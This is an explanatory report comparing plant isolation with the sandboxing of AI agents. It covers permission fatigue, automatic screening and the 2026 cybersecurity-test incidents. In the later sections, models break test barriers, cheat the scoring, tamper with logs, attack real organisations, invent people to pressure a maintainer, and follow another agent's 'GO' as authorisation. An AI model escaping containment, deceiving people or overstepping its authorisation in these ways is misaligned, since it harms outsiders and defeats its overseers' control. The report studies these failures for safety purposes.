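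Manual fallback, which means running the plant by hand, limits how long the public goes without water after an intruder gets in, but it does not keep intruders out. It also depends on people whom the connections may have replaced. The water company with ten control-room staff could not keep someone at all twelve stations around the clock, since that takes 60 people. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The question would have excluded a plant that could run at half capacity for a month, but 48 hours is still not long to recover from a serious attack.

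### Three attacks

Manual fallback had its clearest success in Ukraine, after attackers remotely cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in December 2015. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. The distributors' control systems took far longer to recover, so customers might have been without power much longer if crews could only operate the network by computer.

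In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. As far as anyone has established, they never reached the pipeline's controls. The company still shut the pipeline for several days, partly because it could not rule out the attack spreading, and drivers queued for petrol. Separating the two systems seems to have protected the machinery, but the company did not trust that separation enough to keep the pipeline running.

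The most recent case is the hardest to interpret. In July 2026 Minnesota officials announced that attackers had targeted more than 30 of the state's water systems, though they did not ask residents to change their water use, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). Within days the campaign had reached at least a dozen states, and officials suspected a link to Iran-backed hackers, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). Greig reported that hundreds of water systems were affected, that much of the equipment should never have been on the internet, and that its owners had not segmented it from the rest of their networks.

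Yet ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption to supply or treatment. The published reports don't establish that manual operation was the reason. The attackers may have lacked the skill to do more, or chosen not to. The campaign is good evidence that missing separation lets intruders in, but it doesn't show much about how well plants would cope with intruders trying to cause as much harm as possible.

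### The 2025 guidance on AI

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide to using AI in industrial plants. Its main authors were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre. The guide groups uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing a plant's computers into levels.

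| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Readings that help train a model |
| 1 | Controllers | Small trained models that notice faults or balance loads |
| 2 | Operators' screens for one process | Early warning of trouble with equipment |
| 3 | Supervision and records for the whole site | Forecasts of maintenance, recommendations to operators |
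| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, sometimes working on data from the plant |

Most of the AI at the lower levels is narrow software that makes predictions from sensor readings. Language models are usually used in the office, and the agencies say these models "almost certainly should not" be used for decisions about physical safety. They can produce plausible but false readings, and an operator who acts on one could damage equipment or hurt somebody.

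The agencies say that people remain responsible for safety whatever tools they use. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because trouble can escalate before an operator notices it. Where AI does change the control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from independent sensors and points where a person can step in. Their advice is close to Timothy B. Lee's proposal that people keep control of physical infrastructure, but it allows exceptions.

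They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. If data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer. Their fictional example, an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, shows how useful AI can be under these limits. The system's owner hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The AI system only needs to read sensor data and maintenance records, and a maintenance crew does the rest. The worst outcome the example mentions is that someone replaces a part too early.

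A plant should also be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI system fails. The agencies advise owners to decide in advance how poor its output must get before they stop using it, and to plan how to bypass it. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. One remedy is to train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including a machine's vibration and temperature and their own senses.

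False alarms could weaken this supervision. Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 machines a day, one of which is about to fail, and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones. It will raise about 20 false alarms for every real one. Operators who check 20 healthy machines every day may stop checking carefully, which is why the agencies ask owners to compare false alarms with true ones.

Suppliers could undo an owner's precautions. Some control devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a plant could gain a new outside link by replacing a worn-out controller. The agencies suggest that owners ask whether a product works without continuous internet access and insist on the right to switch off its AI features. A large electricity company can probably get such terms, but a town with one treatment works will usually have to buy what is available.

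### Who has to follow it

The guidance's disclaimer makes every recommendation voluntary and leaves existing legal duties unchanged. The advice is sound, but its weakness is that the owners most likely to follow it already have staff to read a 25-page document about AI in control systems.

Some industries have binding rules. Mandatory security standards for the North American grid require large operators to control the electronic boundaries around their critical systems, and violations can lead to fines. American nuclear plants follow security plans that their regulator has approved, and these plans generally let data flow out of the most critical systems but not into them. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the demand within months after several states and industry groups challenged it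 in court.

Water systems are also numerous and often small. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that the United States has 152,000 public systems, many of them poorly defended. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* that support for stricter oversight and more funding for utilities grew after the summer's attacks. Stricter oversight probably has to come with more funding, because rules alone do not provide small towns with engineers.

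In October 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group whose members include security companies, asked CISA to issue a binding directive on operational technology that would require federal civilian agencies to list their devices, segment their networks and test their backups. CISA declined to comment. The directive would not bind private companies or towns, though the coalition hopes they would copy it. That same month CISA and the National Security Agency published advice on isolating the environments in which developers test AI models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) noted that this advice was voluntary.

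The coalition's policy director, Michael Garcia, told Greig that operational technology often falls between the department that runs the computers and the one that runs the building, "and when no one owns it, no one secures it". Garcia's first recommendations were to name a responsible official, change default passwords and segment networks. Changing a password costs almost nothing, so although cost explains why plants connected their equipment, it does not explain why so many left the connections unguarded.

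### Plants that let AI act

A few industrial sites let AI adjust equipment directly. In 2016, Google's data centres began using software from its DeepMind laboratory that recommended cooling settings to human operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 Google was letting the software choose the settings itself. This closely matches Gwern's argument about why tools become agents.

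Every five minutes, Google's AI system received readings from thousands of sensors and chose new settings. The local control system checked these settings against limits set by the operators, who could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. The AI ran in the cloud and sent its instructions back to the site, so the design did not follow the one-way pattern that the nine agencies later preferred. Under that pattern, people would have had to enter the settings, which was the work Google wanted to eliminate.

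In 2022 the Japanese engineering company Yokogawa let an AI system run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention, and the plant adopted it permanently the following year. This shows that owners will allow an AI direct control when the savings are large and an independent system can reject a bad setting. It is not evidence that a general-purpose agent would be safe in the same position, because the system was narrow and could adjust only a few things.

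Defence may become another reason to give AI access to industrial networks. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on discussions with nearly 70 participants, recommends more AI-enabled defences inside these networks, as well as better preparation for failure. A defensive system that only raises alarms can work with read access. One that blocks attacks within seconds would also need write access, and could then mistakenly cut off a pump that was working properly.

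### From pumps to AI agents

The water company could disconnect its office from the plant for a week and still supply water, although managers would miss their reports and the manufacturer's engineer would have to travel to the site. Full isolation would make many AI agents useless. An email assistant, for example, can do nothing without email. Plants abandoned air gaps even though isolation was much less disruptive for them, so there is little reason to expect companies to isolate such agents.

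One-way access carries over better, at least for agents that read and report. An agent that studies last night's sales and drafts a summary can work from a copy, just as the generator forecast can. An agent that pays invoices cannot work from a copy, so a more useful model for it is the relief valve on a boiler, which opens at a set pressure regardless of the controller's commands. An outside cap on payments, like the one that would have limited the Binance theft, works the same way.

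The comparison is weakest on where the danger comes from. Plant owners built their barriers to keep outsiders away from trusted equipment that did only what it was programmed to do. A sandbox has to hold a system that may look for ways around an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did, and that could come across a forgotten connection during its ordinary work. McGurk's average of 11 connections is therefore more worrying for people who want to contain agents than for plant owners. In 2026, the operators of several AI tests wrongly believed their test environments were closed.

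Industry's record may also make isolation look better than it is, because some plants that seemed well isolated may have been too obscure to attack. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), experts say that attacking industrial systems used to take so much specialised knowledge and effort that many hackers did not try. They say AI is lowering this barrier while also giving defenders new abilities. Office software never had the protection of obscurity, since attackers already know it well.

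Manual fallback is probably the practice most worth copying, and the easiest to lose. If so few industrial organisations can run by hand for more than two days, a company that has handed its bookkeeping to an agent may also struggle to work without it once the bookkeepers have left. The company could have people do the books without the agent for one month a year, at roughly a twelfth of the cost of employing them all year.

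## How Anthropic contains its own products, and what containment costs

In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers wrote that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access had since become routine, and they said it had made Anthropic's developers more productive. Safeguards and training had made failures less likely, but the most damage an agent could do had grown. Agents could also now do work that once took a person or a whole team, so there was more to lose by not using them.

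The cost objection predicts this drift. Kulveit and colleagues would probably blame competitive pressure, though the engineers cite productivity. Anthropic still set some limits. In April it decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release, but the engineers expected broader release of equally capable models once defences improved.

Anthropic sells the products the report describes, so it has an interest in showing that customers can use them safely. The report is most credible where it explains designs the engineers had to change. The engineers describe limiting damage by supervising what an agent does and by restricting what it can do. They have put most of their effort into restricting agents.

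### Three designs

Claude runs code in claude.ai chats inside a temporary container, a closed environment on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. Because nothing runs on the user's own computer, the user faces little risk, but the agent is also less useful. To have Claude tidy up a spreadsheet, the user has to upload a copy and download the result.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works on the developer's own machine because it would be of little use if it couldn't access files and run commands there. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who know what a deletion command does. Its engineers later added a sandbox in which the agent can read files and change those in the project folder without asking, but can't use the network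 unless the user allows it.

Claude Cowork does general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect an office worker to know whether a line of code will delete the right files. Cowork therefore uses a virtual machine with its own operating system. The user picks a folder to share with the virtual machine and can make it read-only, allow changes but not deletions, or allow both. The agent's code can't access anything else on the computer, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

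| Design | What the agent can reach | What the user must judge | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | A workspace on Anthropic's servers, plus any connected services | No individual commands | No direct work on the user's files, no workspace that lasts between sessions |
| Sandbox on a developer's machine (Claude Code) | Most files to read, the project folder to change | Each request to go outside the sandbox | Interruptions when a task needs the network or another folder |
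| Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | The shared folder, plus any connected services | Which folder and services to share | Slower start, other files out of reach |

Anthropic's principle is to match the barrier to the user's ability to supervise. That makes sense for judging commands, but users with more expertise also tend to have access that lets an agent do more damage. Developers are the most likely to have passwords for production systems on their machines, and they get the design that relies most on their attention. PocketOS was a software company, but its expertise did not help when an agent deleted its data in nine seconds.

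### Why people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to the May report, and approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

Neither number proves that people were careless, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and a perfectly attentive person would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a second AI system approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%.

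People lose concentration because careful reading so rarely catches anything dangerous. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and each took ten seconds to read properly, a developer would spend nearly three hours reading for every danger caught. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an academic study of how software practitioners handle these requests, one practitioner complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

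Anthropic's best evidence of inattention comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

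Anthropic's automatic screening software blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so having a person check as well would hardly have helped.

The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The result also suited Anthropic, which was about to replace manual approval with the software. Still, developers who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did would have let more than half through.

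### How isolation can buy autonomy

Approval fatigue makes isolation attractive because a barrier works as well on the thousandth action as on the first. A barrier also makes it unnecessary to ask about most actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. A developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight. Most of those would concern something outside the sandbox, so they would be more worth reading. The figure comes from Anthropic's own staff and does not measure whether sandboxing reduced accidents.

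Other companies have seen a similar effect. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's agents stop 40% less often when they run in a sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

An isolated agent can have more freedom than one without barriers. Anthropic supplies a ready-made closed environment for Claude Code so that developers can leave the agent to work unattended. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. This weakens the objection that isolation is purely a sacrifice.

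People may offset some of the added safety by giving agents more work. If a sandbox cut the damage per failure by 90% and developers responded by giving the agent five times as much to do, the expected harm would fall by only half. Many firms would gladly accept five times the work with half the harm.

### Automatic screening

Anthropic's other answer to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a separate AI model judges risky actions in place of the user. The May report says auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent starts deleting the shared copies on a server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

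The 83% comes from 52 real cases, and the software missed the other 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the software had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The software seldom interrupts ordinary work, where it blocked only 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 actions.

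If an agent attempted 100 overeager actions in a year, auto mode's screening would let about 17 go ahead with whatever access the agent had. A sandbox would allow all 100 inside the project folder but, as long as the sandbox held, would keep them from reaching a production database outside. Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as one layer of protection within a sandbox, not a substitute for one, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

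In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscriptions. It reported that among business customers that had adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more code changes. The keenest users may have adopted it first, which would inflate that figure, but even half that gain would be a large benefit from dropping manual approval.

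### How many people switch the checks off

Anthropic's usage study from February found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it. But interrupting works only if someone is watching and the action is slow enough to stop. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

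Other people keep the prompts but set Claude Code to take some actions without asking. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Nearly all the files must date from 2025, because Claude Code came out that year and UpGuard published its analysis in mid-January 2026. Of these files, 22.2% allowed any deletion command without a prompt, and 14.5% allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything the developer can. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because developers normally keep such files private and those who publish them may be less careful.

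Codex users have the same habits. Within OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". They also warn that frustration with approvals drives people to Codex's Full Access mode, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything.

Surveys are more reassuring. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April and found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners who used a range of agents about permissions. About 21% approved requests by default and 34% had become less careful over time, but 22% refused to give blanket permission.

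The surveys and Anthropic's usage data conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys count people and the usage data count sessions, and heavy users account for far more sessions each. Someone can also honestly deny running an agent on autopilot because they've forgotten that, months ago, they gave it permission to run any Python program. Most people probably keep some kind of check on their agents, but a large minority don't, and the people who use agents most are the most likely to let them act without approval.

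There is less evidence about sandboxes. Betts and colleagues report that about a third of requests on platforms that support Cursor's sandbox run inside it. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that most agent products include some form of sandbox, but that it is often off by default. Many people who work without a sandbox may therefore never have decided against one, which suggests that turning it on by default could do more than a warning. An employer can also require a sandbox, as OpenAI (2026) does for employees who run Codex, through a setting they cannot override.

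### What the barriers cost

The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, including the agent loop, which passes messages between the user, the model and its tools. This was the strictest of Anthropic's designs because nothing outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find out why.

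The engineers moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside it. Claude can now answer the user even when the virtual machine crashes, and they consider the loss of security minimal because any code the agent runs is still behind the barrier. They also moved out local connectors, small programs that link Claude to other software on the same computer. Updates to the virtual machine kept breaking them, and some had to communicate with databases outside it anyway. Each change had a good reason, as did each new link between a plant and its office network.

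Isolation also hides the agent's activity from security staff. Large companies run software that monitors their computers for suspicious behaviour, but it registers Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot monitor what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of the agent's activity afterwards, though its engineers concede that this is not the same as live monitoring. If an attacker took control of the agent, isolation would limit the damage but could also delay discovery of the attack.

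OpenAI addresses this problem with detailed logs from the agent itself, which record what the user asked for, which actions someone approved, what the tools returned and which network connections the system blocked. When the company's security software raises an alarm about Codex, another AI system reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The logs would be useful even without a virtual machine hiding the agent's activity. As McKerchar points out, security software detects what a program does but not what its user intended, so an agent deleting the wrong folder looks normal.

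Containment also creates more mundane problems that recur more often. Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines for Cursor on Apple computers because virtual machines start too slowly and use too much memory. Even with a lighter sandbox, Cursor's agents kept rerunning blocked commands without asking for the permission they needed, so the engineers had to rewrite the error messages to show which restriction had blocked the command.

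Containment has to be maintained after launch. Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new ability. A company with strict egress control has to update its list of permitted addresses whenever an agent needs a new service. McKerchar of Sophos, which sells security products, warns that this becomes a real burden across many agents. McKerchar also concedes that trial projects have failed because companies restricted their agents until they were useless.

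### When isolation is worth the cost

A firm should isolate an agent when

expected damage avoided > usefulness lost + upkeep

The figures in this example are invented. A firm's 40 developers use coding agents that carry out two million actions a year. One action in a million causes a harmful failure, so the firm can expect two failures a year. Each failure costs $300,000 if the agent can reach live systems and $20,000 if a sandbox confines it to a project folder. The sandbox therefore avoids $560,000 of damage a year.

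However, the sandbox blocks or slows some work, so each developer loses 25 hours a year. At $100 an hour, the lost time costs the whole firm $100,000. Maintaining the sandbox costs another $100,000 in engineer time. The firm should isolate its agents, since it would avoid $560,000 of damage for $200,000.

The answer changes if most of the damage falls on customers who can't use the firm's service during a failure. If the firm bears only 30% of the damage, isolation saves it $168,000 but costs $200,000, so it will leave its agents unisolated, even though isolation would make the firm and its customers a combined $360,000 a year better off. With these figures, the firm has a financial reason to isolate its agents only if it bears more than about 36% of the damage.

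Reducing the number of prompts can also lower the net cost of isolation. Suppose each developer has been reading 50 prompts a day at ten seconds each, 240 days a year, and the sandbox removes 84% of them. That saves the firm 1,120 hours a year, worth $112,000, and cuts the net cost to $88,000.

| Invented case | Damage avoided, as the firm counts it | Usefulness lost plus upkeep | Does the firm isolate? |
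|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all the damage | $560,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Bears 30% of the damage | $168,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Bears 30%, and the sandbox replaces prompts that people were reading | $168,000 | $88,000 | Yes |

A sandbox saves time only where people were still reading the prompts. Developers who have already switched them off have no interruptions for it to remove, so they will see it only as a nuisance. The firms that most need isolation may therefore find it least appealing.

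Few firms know their own chance of a harmful failure, but they can calculate how frequent failures must be to justify a sandbox. In the example, a sandbox reduces the cost of each failure by $280,000 and costs $200,000 a year before any saving on prompts. A firm that bears all the damage should therefore use a sandbox if it expects a failure more often than about once every 17 months. A manager can probably judge that frequency more easily than a chance of one in a million.

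The rule works poorly for losses that would bankrupt the firm. A company worth $1 million whose agent could do $50 million of damage can lose only the $1 million, so its owners have little financial reason to worry about the rest. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to pay the full amount would care how much access the agent had. Making isolation cheaper also helps. Anthropic has published its sandbox software for anyone to use, which saves other firms from building their own.

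Making firms pay for the damage they cause does not always lead them to take enough precautions. Knight Capital had no automatic cut-off, even though it bore its own trading loss. Customers can demand compensation in their contracts or take their business elsewhere, but outsiders can do neither. In 2026, AI evaluations reached the systems of outside organisations that had no say in how well the developers isolated their tests.

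## Security tests that reached real systems in 2026

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models under test had acted against outside organisations. The tests measured how well the models could hack, so these incidents are very different from an office assistant deleting email. They are useful here because the testers published unusually detailed accounts of what the models did and how the barriers were supposed to contain them.

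### How the tests work

The tests were versions of capture-the-flag, an exercise also used to train human security specialists. The organiser sets up a small network, such as one for an invented company, and hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on one of its machines. The player has to break in and copy the text by any method. Scoring is easy because the text is either right or wrong. AI companies run such tests before they release a model to find out what safeguards it will need.

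During the tests, the companies switch off safeguards that customers normally get, mainly screening software that blocks requests for help with hacking. Leaving it on would end the test almost immediately, so the test would measure the software rather than the model. When Anthropic later ran its screening software on the records of three incidents, it flagged the instructions before Claude had done anything. Anthropic's models kept their ordinary safety training, while OpenAI had also made its models less likely to refuse.

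When a test runs with the safeguards off, nearly all the protection comes from the barrier around it, and the system inside that barrier has instructions to attack.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

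The agents were trying to steal the answers to their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

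The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the flag by cheating, but they believed the scoring would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI had put a barrier between the tests and the internet and checked it beforehand, but the models broke through it more than once. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July heavy agent activity brought down an internal service, and security staff rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been using it for. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had got past the barrier again. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

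Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unapproved channel. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and in the process tried to tamper with logs.

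Redwood Research says the investigators took no payment from OpenAI. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's repairs. Their report is good independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI missed the warnings in May.

Some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left without joining in. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO", which it took for authorisation. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but here the message came from a fellow agent instead of an outside attacker.

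### Anthropic's three incidents, then a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

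An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

The Claude model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented target, and obtained several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, which stayed in the registry for just under an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that examine new packages. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. An internal research model broke into a third company's systems and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

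Neither of the two organisations Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything. The incidents might never have been discovered if OpenAI's agents had been less conspicuous.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who ran the exercise a hundred times would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. The number of actions matters here as much as it did for the company with 5,000 calendar users, and AI companies run more tests with each new model.

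In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, then broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. A working command would very probably have prevented the break-in.

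### The UK institute's test

AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to see what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

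In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The sandbox between the agents and AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break it. But it did not protect the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a test and had only their own judgment to rely on.

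### Broken, missing and removed barriers

| Test | State of the barrier to the internet | What the testers expected | What might have prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In place, and the models broke it | No internet access | A second barrier behind the first, and live monitoring |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Never in place | No internet access | Checking for a connection before each test |
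| AISI | Removed on purpose | Agents would only download tools | Egress control |

Only OpenAI's case is evidence against isolation. It shows that a barrier limits damage "whatever causes the failure" only if the system behind it cannot break it. That condition hardly mattered for Knight Capital's trading program, but it matters a great deal for a model that can find weaknesses its testers don't know about, and it will matter more as models improve.

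Anthropic's case is more like that of plant owners who believed in air gaps that no longer existed, because nobody had to break through a barrier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) says Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

AISI's decision had been reasonable for weaker models but, by its own account, it did not revisit that decision soon enough. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. Designing them for this one would have taken some thought, since agents may have a good reason to download code from a site where they could also post it. A rule that allowed downloads and blocked posts would have kept much of the test's realism.

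### What Anthropic concluded in September

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to think the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It named two alignment failures. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

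To test for bias, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence the model had seen during its incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described about 1% that way. The gap overstates the bias somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original model often didn't discuss the question. Still, it had described 72% of the same evidence as part of a simulation.

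The evidence that the model was reckless comes from replaying the incident with small changes. The researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. The model refrained from publishing the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet.

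A reminder about the limits of the task became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. These runs lasted for hundreds or thousands of actions, so a warning in the opening instructions might have had little effect by the time it was needed.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, generally knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero, so telling the model which systems were off limits might have protected the company.

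In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the one model to stop by itself was its most recent, a research model. Researchers later used the same method to replay that model's moment of recognition and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the original outcome seems to have depended a good deal on luck.

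Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it identified one decision it now regrets. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and on these tasks it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other did not practise on such tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, so Anthropic chose it. This is a version of the cost objection within training, since Anthropic gave up a restraint because people preferred working without it.

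### Would newer models do the same?

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor simulated the surrounding internet and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. A second set of simulations gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the sandbox's limits.

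| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The figures for the hacking exercise come from 150 runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the older models that had attacked real organisations. Mythos 5 did exceptionally badly on this measure, and its successors returned to roughly the earlier level. The sandbox figures show a more convincing improvement over time.

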